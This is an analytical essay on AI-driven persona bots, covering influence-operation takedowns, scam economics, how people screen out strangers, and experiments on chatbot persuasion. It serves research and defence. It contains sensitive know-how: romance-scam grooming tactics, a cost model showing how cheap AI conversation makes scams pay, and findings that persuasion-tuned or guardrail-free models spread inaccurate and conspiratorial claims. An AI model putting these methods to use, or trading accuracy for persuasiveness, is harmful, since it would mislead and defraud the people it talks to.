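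Paying for advertisements does not guarantee an audience either. The Burke Institute's network spent around $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and Meta counted about 200 accounts following its Pages and about 200 following its Instagram accounts. That is about $16 per follower, or more if some accounts followed both. The operation did better on Telegram, where its channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. However, many of those channels covered politics in general and only sometimes mentioned the institute.

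A view is even weaker evidence of attention than a follow. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation whose videos got about 255,000 views on YouTube, with no evidence that they resonated more widely. Account counts are no better, because they measure how much an operator built rather than how many people paid attention. The network that X took down in 2026, for example, had 200,000 accounts.

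Better evidence comes from what people do elsewhere. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces a Clemson University study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The researchers followed the stories through social media and into Google searches. Searches are a good sign that people noticed a story, because searching takes some effort and the campaign's operator doesn't control the count. However, people may look up a story because they doubt it.

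By this stricter standard, most of the operations did badly. Most of the content that Anthropic discovered drew little or no real engagement, and the widest reach came through state radio and television. Among the 30 covert operations OpenAI had exposed in two and a half years, those that got content into real media outlets also tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, considers it an open question whether any of this changed opinions, even though AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of propaganda.

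### Scams as the rival use

Alexander expected deceptive chatbots to be used mainly for scams rather than politics. Figures in a Meta report support him, at least on the number of accounts. Meta removed one network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that lured people into gift-card fraud, and another of about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, apparently mass-produced for later scams. By comparison, the twelve influence networks whose sizes the report gives had about 1,900 accounts, Pages and groups in total.

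The comparison is rough because it leaves out the throwaway accounts behind Doppelganger, a persistent Russian campaign that tries to run huge numbers of advertisements, most of which Meta blocks before anyone sees them. It also counts accounts rather than conversations. The dormant accounts said hardly anything to anyone, and the gift-card network contacted people only after they had reacted to the AI-generated pictures it used as bait. It then told them that they had won a prize and would have to pay a fee to release it.

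Still, scammers have a stronger reason than propagandists to keep talking. A romance scam may need a long, affectionate correspondence before the victim sends money, which makes it the closest real equivalent to Alexander's false friend. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance and investment fraud, gambling schemes, and impersonating the police. Scammers also find out quickly whether a conversation worked, while propagandists may never know, as Dark Clark's padded reports suggest.

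Meta found that criminals still struggle to automate the financial side of fraud, such as setting up convincing companies to receive payments and laundering the proceeds. Company reports can't show how bots' time divides between fraud and politics, because companies choose which cases to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, covers romance scams alongside four covert influence operations, but that doesn't mean the two are about equally common. Alexander was probably right about volume, though nobody has published a count for conversations in particular.

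### Who gains from the bots

Alexander also thought that established powers would gain more from the technology than fringe groups would. Most of the operators in these reports do serve governments or paying customers. Since Meta began publishing its findings, it has traced 53 influence networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China, though some may not have worked for the state. One of the Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's June report probably came from a private company serving provincial governments. The Malaysian platform offered to boost a sitting prime minister, and the Kenyan posts praised a cabinet secretary.

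One exception is the Bangladeshi operator, who supported a party that had lost power in 2024, though Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. Another is the MEK, which has been in opposition for decades. Meta removed 88 accounts that it linked to a third, a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria. The expatriate's network produced news sites for ten countries and had about 500 Instagram followers.

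Whether Alexander was right depends on whether gains are measured by output or by reach. AI probably increased small operators' output the most, in proportion. One person in a district of Bangladesh could produce at least 300 false stories, which would once have taken a small newsroom, while a state that already employs a newsroom saves some wages. But Anthropic couldn't show that the Bangladeshi stories found a wider audience, and the station in Bangui broadcast every day. Established powers did better on reach because they already had radio stations, television channels and money for staff, and language models don't give fringe groups an audience.

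Foreign states complicate the argument because they are powerful at home but outsiders in the countries they target. A Russian agency that poses as a Hungarian news site has a state's budget, but its site is unknown and so has little credibility with readers. If it failed to find an audience, we could infer little about how well a country's own government or largest parties might do with the same tools.

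### Operations that nobody has found

All these cases involve operators who were caught. If incompetent operations are easier to catch, the record will make persona bots look less effective than they are. Suppose 20 out of 100 operations reach many people. If investigators catch half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they will find 40 failures and two successes, and estimate a success rate of about 5% instead of 20%.

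Some of the evidence fits this worry. Yang and Menczer found fox8 through a mistake that a slightly more careful operator would have avoided. Two Six Technologies, a contractor that studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, found them behaving more like people instead of flooding the site, partly to escape detection. Meta maintains that such networks can still be detected by their behaviour, but it can only know this about the networks it has found.

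AI companies also can't easily see operators who use downloadable models. CyberScoop describes a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models. OpenAI learned of it from reports that a user uploaded to ChatGPT, and had evidence of only one ChatGPT account belonging to the operation. Without those uploads, OpenAI might never have learned of the rest.

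Early detection also distorts the record, because Anthropic sees an operation while its content is still being produced. In several cases it banned the operators before they could build an audience. Those operations count as having reached nobody, but they might have reached many people if Anthropic had not banned them.

Other biases work in the opposite direction, making operations look more successful than they are. Anthropic says it publishes its most notable and novel cases, so the typical operation may be even less effective than those in its report. Successful operations can also be easier to find, because journalists and rival governments investigate stories that spread. If investigators in the example caught half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, they would know of ten successes and eight failures, and would think that most operations worked. How many operations are found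 also depends on how many people are looking. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, points out that the United States has dismantled much of its capacity to counter foreign disinformation, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center.

Which bias is stronger probably depends on whether the bots work in public or in private. A public campaign that reaches millions of people leaves posts, articles and searches that outsiders can study, so a long series of large, undetected successes seems unlikely. Private conversations leave almost nothing for outsiders to find. Anthropic could investigate the case of the copied activist because the agent ran on Claude. If the operators had run a model on their own computers, only Telegram and the man's contacts could have noticed.

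## How people screen out strangers who contact them

A persona bot's message to a stranger achieves nothing unless the stranger reads it. Most people ignore most strangers who contact them, as they did long before language models existed. They screen messages by habit, with software, and by relying on people they know to show them whom to trust.

| Channel | Habits | Software | Social defences |
|---|---|---|---|
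| Phone | Letting unknown numbers ring, waiting for a voicemail | Caller display, call screening, blocked numbers | Answering only people in one's contacts |
| Email | Deleting messages from unknown senders | Spam and phishing filters | Introductions from colleagues |
| Social media | Ignoring replies and private messages | Limits on who may reply or write | Mutual friends, small communities, local jargon |
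| Surveys and advertising | Refusing to take part, looking past advertisements | Ad blockers | Asking friends what they recommend |

### Calls, emails and advertisements

The best figures are for phone calls. Collins (2026), in *42% of People Never Answer Calls from Numbers They Don't Recognize*, reports an American poll in which 42% of people said they never answered calls from unknown numbers, 34% rarely, 17% sometimes and 5% always. Older people were the least likely to answer, contrary to the stereotype that they are trusting.

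In YouGov's *Would you or would you not typically answer your phone* (2025), 69% of 6,315 British adults said they would not typically answer an unknown number. Hiya's *Eroding trust is crippling the voice channel* reports that, across six countries, 14% of people answer immediately, 28% reject the call and 41% wait to see if the caller leaves a voicemail. Hiya sells call-screening services and so gains from distrust of the phone, but its figures are broadly consistent with the polls.

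It is harder to tell whether people answer less than they used to. In 2020, Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* found that 19% of Americans generally answered such calls. That can't be compared directly with the 5% who now say they always do, since someone who generally answers may still ignore some calls. How people treat unknown callers also seems to vary by country. An older YouGov survey of 18 countries found that only 26% of people never answered them.

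Ignoring these calls is reasonable, even if people miss some they would have wanted. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in February* (2026) classifies 58% of that month's automated calls as telemarketing or scams.

Software mostly helps people decide which calls to answer. Yonder's *Experiences of suspicious calls, texts and app messages* (2024) found that, among British landline users who had caller display and answered at least some calls, just over 90% used it to choose which to answer. Far fewer have software that stops or questions callers. Commsrisk, a website about risks in the telecoms business, reports that 26% of British landline users use a call-screening service and 25% of smartphone users screen calls with a phone function or an app.

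Email screening relies more on software, because filters remove much unwanted mail before anyone sees it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a filter for phishing, in which a sender tries to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. The paper reports that the model judged 97.25% of 381 emails correctly and never flagged a legitimate one.

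The same researchers emailed 101 people in four groups to see who would click. In the control group 12% did, compared with 54% of those who got an email from human experts and 54% of those who got one personalised by an AI. Each group had only about 25 people, too few to tell whether the AI was as good as the experts. But the gap between these two groups and the control group is unlikely to be due to chance, so a message that seems to concern the reader can overcome the habit of ignoring strangers.

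A persona bot's first messages may not contain the links or requests that filters can recognise in phishing emails. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, ran romance-scam conversations through three widely used content filters, which are designed to catch things like hate speech and harassment. The filters flagged none of the conversations, apparently because friendly and supportive messages look harmless.

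Pollsters and advertisers meet the same resistance. Response rates to phone surveys have fallen for decades, and people ignore many of the advertisements on a page. Even when people read an advertisement, it may work less well once they recognise it as advertising. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, pooled the results of 61 papers and found that labelling content as sponsored made people think less of the brand and find the content less credible.

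### Whether people believe strangers by default

A theory from consumer research predicts this effect of labels. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed that people learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* describes the model's "change-of-meaning principle", under which people respond differently to an action once they recognise it as a tactic. For example, a stranger's compliment seems kind until the stranger mentions an investment. Most studies have found that this knowledge makes people more resistant to persuasion, although *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, reports that the results vary considerably.

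Under this model, people have little protection from a persuader they don't recognise as one. Someone who mistakes a persona bot for another parent in a discussion about schools has no reason to think about sales tactics. People should get better at protecting themselves as they learn how persona bots behave, just as they learned to recognise telemarketers.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people are always on guard against being misled. Listeners want true information, but speakers want to produce an effect, and a false statement sometimes does that better. If people believed everything, others would deceive them so often that listening would no longer be worthwhile. Since people do rely heavily on what others tell them, they must be fairly good at judging whom and what to believe. The paper compares this to walking down a crowded street, where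 people trust each other not to collide but also pay a little attention to everyone's path, usually without noticing.

Sperber (2013) argued in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, a later reply to a critic, that this vigilance is much of the reason people tell the truth. It deters the operator of a persona bot less, because the operator can abandon a discredited account and open another.

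One form of vigilance is comparing a claim with what one already believes. The more the two conflict, the more likely a person is to reject the claim, according to *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*. A good argument can overcome this by showing that the claim fits with things the person already accepts, and bots that argue with people use this method. The other way to overcome it is trust in the speaker, according to *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, and Alexander's false friends rely on that trust.

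Hugo Mercier, who wrote *Epistemic Vigilance* with Sperber and others, has made the best-known case that people are hard to fool. His book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), which he discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that politicians, preachers and advertisers find it very difficult to persuade large numbers of people. This gives reason to doubt that bots could do much by repeating slogans. It is less reassuring about bots that hold conversations, because they could answer each person's objections and spend months earning their trust, which mass persuaders can't do.

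Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that without a trigger, the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them. He sets out this truth-default theory in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021). *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* argues that this default is useful, since communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time. Levine's favourite evidence comes from experiments in which a research assistant poses as another participant and the real participants almost never suspect it.

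Sperber and colleagues had already objected to the idea that people trust others by default. They asked how people who become vigilant only when circumstances call for it could recognise those circumstances without already being vigilant.

Sperber and colleagues also disputed an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues that seemed to show that people automatically believe what they are told. Participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then learned whether each one was true. People distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed them at first and had no chance to correct the belief. Sperber and colleagues replied that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsehood would matter to people, the effect disappeared.

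Evidence from the internet seems to favour Sperber. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. But such experiments generally ask people to judge whether something is true, which Levine counts as a trigger. The results may therefore reveal little about how people read a discussion thread when nobody has asked them to judge it.

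Levine and Sperber could both be right about persona bots, because people can believe that an account belongs to a person without believing what it says. The students in Doshi and colleagues' trial showed no suspicion of the bots among them, as Levine would expect. Someone who suspects nothing might still reject a bot's opinion on vaccines because it conflicts with their own, as Sperber would expect. The hardest claims to guard against are ordinary ones that conflict with nothing the reader believes, such as a remark about a relative who felt ill after an injection.

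### What famous people's inboxes show

Alexander based his case on his own inbox. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that large numbers of mediocre arguers already fake shallow friendships with him to win his support, and that he ignores almost all of them. He responds to people he knows, people with some vague endorsement from his community, and people who have said something original. Other famous people accept replies only from verified accounts or accounts they follow. If persistent strangers were good at changing minds, famous people would have odder beliefs than everyone else, and Alexander doesn't think they do.

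He thought ordinary users had defences too. Many belong to small online communities where people know each other at least a little. Outsiders struggle with the jargon and the standards of argument, and he expected off-the-shelf chatbots to struggle as well.

The phone polls support part of this, since they show large numbers of ordinary people ignoring strangers. But a ringing phone is easier to ignore than a written message, which people may read before deciding whether to pay attention to the sender. Fame also matters, because someone who gets hundreds of approaches a week has to ignore most of them, and so has more practice and less reason to answer than someone who gets one friendly message a month.

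Alexander's comparison between famous people and everyone else is also only an impression. Even if it is accurate, it is about strangers who argue badly and have limited time, and a persona bot may argue well and have plenty of time.

He admitted that the argument has one "hole", because some people do answer random bad-faith objections under their posts. Others want strangers to argue with them, as on ChangeMyView, the source of Olejnik's test discussions. Strangers there can reply without anyone vouching for them, and a user who ignored them all would have no reason to post.

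Some of the defences have also weakened since Alexander wrote in 2023. He described nearly blocking a woman who sent him a friend request on Facebook, until she explained that she read his blog. He assumed no spambot could do this, and they had a good conversation. He expected to block more people like her if chatbots improved, and a language model can now easily mention someone's blog. Jargon is probably a weaker barrier too, since the agent in the MEK-linked operation could copy a real activist's style. Personal acquaintance has held up better, because an operator can't get it just by using a better model.

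### Why scammers used to make implausible claims

Scammers also have to decide which recipients are worth their time. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why scammers seemed to make their work harder by naming a country that many readers already associated with scams. On one website that collected scam emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the promised money, and another 34% named some other West African country. Since the scammers were already lying about the money, they could just as easily have claimed to be in another country, such as Portugal.

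Herley's answer was that sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply begins a correspondence that takes work. Call a target viable if they will eventually pay. Let *d* be the share of targets who are viable, *G* the net gain from one of them, and *C* the cost of a conversation with someone who never pays. Approaching everyone is profitable when

*d* × *G* > (1 − *d*) × *C*.

Suppose one person in 1,000 would fall for a scam and earn the scammer $2,000. The scammer then gains an average of $2 for each person approached. If a wasted conversation costs $20, the waste averages $19.98 per person, and the scammer loses about $18 on each. If it costs 20 cents, the scammer makes about $1.80 on each.

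This calculation assumes that everyone approached answers. Most people don't, so *d* should be the share of viable targets among those who reply, and unanswered messages add to the cost of each conversation. The scammer can change *d* by changing the first email. Some invented figures show why an absurd email could be the better choice.

| First email | Replies | Viable targets among them | Result at $20 per wasted conversation | Result at $0.20 |
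|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 10,000 | 10 | Loss of $179,800 | Profit of $18,002 |
| Absurd | 200 | 4 | Profit of $4,080 | Profit of $7,961 |

The absurd email loses six of the ten people who would have paid. If each conversation costs the scammer $20, that loss is well worth it, because the email also puts off 9,794 people who would have replied without paying. At 20 cents a conversation, those people cost the scammer little, and the plausible email earns more than twice as much as the absurd one. A scammer whose conversations are cheap therefore doesn't need to select the gullible, and can write an opening message that sensible people might answer.

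Schneier and Raghavan (2023) applied Herley's model to language models soon after ChatGPT appeared, in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. They argued that the labour of persuading people who replied, rather than the number of replies, had limited scams. They expected far more people to fall for a subtle and flexible scammer than for one claiming to be the son of a Nigerian king.

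Cheap conversation also reduces how much scammers lose to bad luck. If each conversation has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, Herley calculates a 37% chance that 1,000 of them will produce no victim. At $20 each, the scammer has then lost $20,000 and can't tell whether the plan was bad or just unlucky. At 20 cents each, the loss is $200. Because wasted conversations cost scammers less, it is also less effective to waste their time with people who pretend to be interested, a defence Herley recommended.

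However, scammers have not yet automated everything. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-scam operations, mostly trafficked workers from compounds in Southeast Asia. All 34 who were asked about AI said they used ChatGPT daily, for example to translate messages or draft replies. But none of the insiders described an operation that ran entirely on language models. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper. This is consistent with the earlier comparison between a language model and a minimum-wage worker, because a trafficked worker does not get the minimum wage and may handle dozens of conversations at once.

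Herley's inequality can also describe political persuasion if *G* is the value of a changed mind to the operator. If one conversation in 1,000 succeeds, a changed mind has to be worth at least $19,980 when a wasted conversation costs $20, but only about $200 when it costs 20 cents. Hardly any campaign would pay $19,980 to change one mind, though one in a very close election might consider paying $200.

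### Where the defences fail

A stranger who builds a friendship slowly can get past most of these defences because no single message looks very suspicious. Gressel and colleagues describe how a romance scam often begins with a text that seems to have reached the wrong number. Scam workers then ask about the person's job, family, hobbies and daily routine. They move promising targets to an encrypted app, where the original platform's safeguards can't detect the scam. They bring up investments gradually and may wait weeks or months before asking for money.

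The personas are designed to avoid suspicion too. One survivor of a compound in Myanmar posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry. The job explained why she had money, and most men wouldn't ask for details.

To test whether a language model could build this kind of trust, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each partner. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was a bot using language models. They reported trusting the bot more. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the bot, compared with 18% for the human.

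These percentages amount to about ten people and four people. The bot recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app itself. The human partners had six hours of training and lacked a real scammer's experience. The volunteers had also agreed to talk to strangers, a step that most of the defences prevent. The experiment does suggest that once people have started talking to a bot, they may not realise what it is even after a week of conversation.

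Lonely people have more reason to answer a stranger and fewer friends who might point out that something is wrong. Scammers know this, and Gressel and colleagues found that scam workers look for people who seem lonely, responsive and unsceptical, and drop those who answer rarely or keep expressing doubts. This selection currently protects many people, because their doubts make them too expensive to pursue. If conversation became cheap enough, an operator could keep talking to the doubters as well.

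A hijacked account defeats the social defences. In the "stuck in London" scam, which Herley mentions, someone takes over a Facebook account and writes to the owner's friends, pretending that the owner is stranded and needs money. The message comes from a person the friends know, so limits on strangers don't stop it and vouching works in the scammer's favour. When Herley wrote, a scammer had to improvise answers to each friend. A language model with access to the account's old messages could answer them all at once, in something close to the owner's style. Calling the owner would usually expose the fraud, but people tend to call when they are asked for money, and they have much less reason to when a friend offers a political opinion.

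Most of the defences described here control who may contact a person, so people who only read have the fewest. Someone who never answers strangers and accepts messages only from friends can still read an argument between two strangers under a news story. They can doubt what they read, but they may not see the argument as an attempt to persuade them, because neither stranger has approached them. These readers also change Herley's calculation. A scammer gains nothing from talking to someone who never pays, but a propagandist can lose an argument with one stubborn opponent and still benefit if enough other people are reading.

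## Whether a conversation with an AI changes beliefs

After a stranger replies, a persona bot still has to change their mind, and researchers have tested this step more thoroughly than any other. In experiments, talking with a language model for about ten minutes usually moves people's stated opinions by 2 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. Much of the change tends to fade within months.

### The main experiments

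Much of this research follows from a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) reproduces the chatbot's one-paragraph instructions. The researchers gave the model the theory and the person's belief in it on a scale from 0 to 100, and told it to persuade the person in simple language, starting from their own reasoning. With these instructions, the model produced 1.4 million words of conversation. Participants believed their theories less afterwards, and the effect was still present two months later.

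Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied persuasion on ordinary political issues in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). The study had 76,977 British participants and covered 19 models and 707 issues. Each person rated their agreement with some political statements from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model that argued for a particular side, and then rated the statements again. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes.

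The average set-up moved people by 9.4 points relative to a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation, and by 15.2 points if they had started out disagreeing. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would raise these figures to 15.9 and 26.1 points.

Americans' preferences between presidential candidates changed much less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises an experiment that Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues published in Nature. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the bot's candidate rose by 2–3 points. Campaign news can't easily explain this, because the people who talked to each bot moved towards that bot's candidate.

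The team ran similar experiments in Canada, Poland and Massachusetts. The table takes its sample sizes from Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* and its results from Vargiu and Nai and from Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

| Place | Participants | Subject | Shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 2,300 | Harris or Trump | Almost 4 points towards Harris among Trump supporters; just over 2 towards Trump among Harris supporters |
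| Canada | About 1,500 | 2025 national election | About 10 points |
| Poland | About 2,100 | 2025 national election | About 10 points |
| Massachusetts | About 500 | Legalising psychedelic drugs | More than 10 points, the largest of the four |

Americans probably moved least because they already knew the candidates so well, especially Trump. Scientific American reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, and few Massachusetts voters probably had long-held views on psychedelics.

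Vargiu and Nai compare these shifts with political advertising, which changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is rough because someone whose rating of a candidate rises by 3 points may still vote the same way, and because advertisers can't count on anyone's attention for three rounds of messages.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Conversations with an AI persuade people more than written messages from one. In the Science study, some participants read a 200-word argument written by a model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's argument moved them by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 3 points more. GPT-4.5's argument moved them by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.6. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one,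 but that study was much smaller and so more likely to miss a difference of this size.

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned the models different strategies. Telling a model to offer facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Both may work better when a person uses them, if listeners doubt that a machine can sympathise with them.

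Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims directly, so something else about conversations with more claims might explain part of the increase. But the pattern held across models and training methods, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the conditions.

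Training models specifically to persuade also helped, depending on the method. Teaching them to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect. A more successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to change it most. This raised the effect of downloadable models by 2.3 points, from 7.3, but that of leading commercial models by less than one point.

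With this method, a model with only 8 billion parameters became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Like the models Olejnik tested, one that small can run on an operator's own computer. Getting the training data would be harder, because it records real people's opinions before and after each conversation. At £3 per participant, 56,283 conversations would cost about £170,000. A government could easily afford that, but someone like the lone operator in Bangladesh probably couldn't.

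A model's size mattered less than its training. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points after OpenAI trained them differently in the later stages. That is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

### Contests with skilled people

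Earlier research suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis in which Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do. Those experiments predate the current generation of models.

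Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of newer models with that of 56 competitive debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Each persuader, human or AI, tried to move participants towards one side of a British policy question in a typed conversation that usually lasted about 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

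| Persuaders | Average effect in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 12.9 |

Even the most persuasive person, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of only 9.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group.

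During eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their old conversations had persuaded the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to rule out chance.

The AI models did better because they could write more in less time. They wrote an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to human message length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. People stayed for about as many turns as they had without the limits, so early departures don't explain the drop. The debaters were restricted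 too, as they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

A persona bot in a live chat would need the same speed limit, because no person types 294 words in a second. Participants rated the slower models as more human. The limit is looser in a forum, where long posts are common and nobody expects an instant answer. Even with the limit, the operator gets something close to a coached champion debater for every conversation. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for 14 minutes. At the token prices assumed earlier, a leading model could hold the same conversation for well under a dollar.

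In another test by the same team, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

### Tailoring arguments to the person

A bot that knows someone's age, job and politics could choose the arguments most likely to appeal to them. The results of two prominent experiments seem to conflict on how much this helps.

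In the first study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated subjects such as school uniforms against either another person or GPT-4. The researchers assigned the sides, and each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

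The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with the personal data than when it was a human without the data, with a margin of error from 26% to 161%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81% increase turns even odds, 1 to 1, into 1.81 to 1, or a chance of about 64%. The result can therefore also be stated as GPT-4 being more persuasive than a person 64% of the time, leaving out ties. Without the data, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from a human opponent. People who received the data did no better than people who didn't.

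In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested several kinds of tailoring. Some models received only the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, while others were trained using that information and nine facts about the participant, such as age and party. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Salvi and colleagues' 81% figure compares GPT-4 with data to a person without data, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human debater. GPT-4 without data raised the odds by 22%. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives about 1.5, so the data alone raised the odds by about half. That estimate barely reached statistical significance, with 150 debates in each group, and small experiments that find an effect tend to overstate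 it.

The format probably matters too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which made its choice of argument important. They suspect the personal data changed which issues GPT-4 raised rather than how it wrote. A model with seven longer turns can cover many arguments, and it learns from the replies what the other person cares about.

For long conversations, the Science study's estimate deserves more weight because its sample was much larger. Tailoring could still be useful in the short replies that persona bots usually write. Neither experiment tested what a bot posing as a friend would learn about someone over months, which is much more detailed than a list of demographic facts.

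### Persuasion and accuracy

If people are persuaded by the number of claims, making a model more persuasive could also make it less accurate, because it may run out of true claims. Overall, 81% of the claims in the Science study were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals. But the more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate.

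The false claims seem to be a by-product of this, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the election experiments, bots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although the researchers told them all to stick to the facts.

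Participants rarely noticed when their partner made inaccurate claims. In the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers had almost no relationship to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one).

On most policy questions both sides have some honest evidence, so these experiments don't show whether an AI can talk people into something false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, January 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75 out of 100. GPT-4o then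 argued for or against the theory.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its guardrails, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The model raised belief by 13.7 points when it argued for the theories and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against them. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99. No group had a neutral conversation, but a general drift in people's answers couldn't have moved the two groups in opposite directions.

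The model lowered belief by at least 40 points in 16% of people when it argued against a conspiracy theory, and raised it by that much in 8% when it argued for one. Participants still preferred the version that promoted conspiracies and found its arguments stronger, less adversarial and more informative, perhaps because it agreed with suspicions they already partly held.

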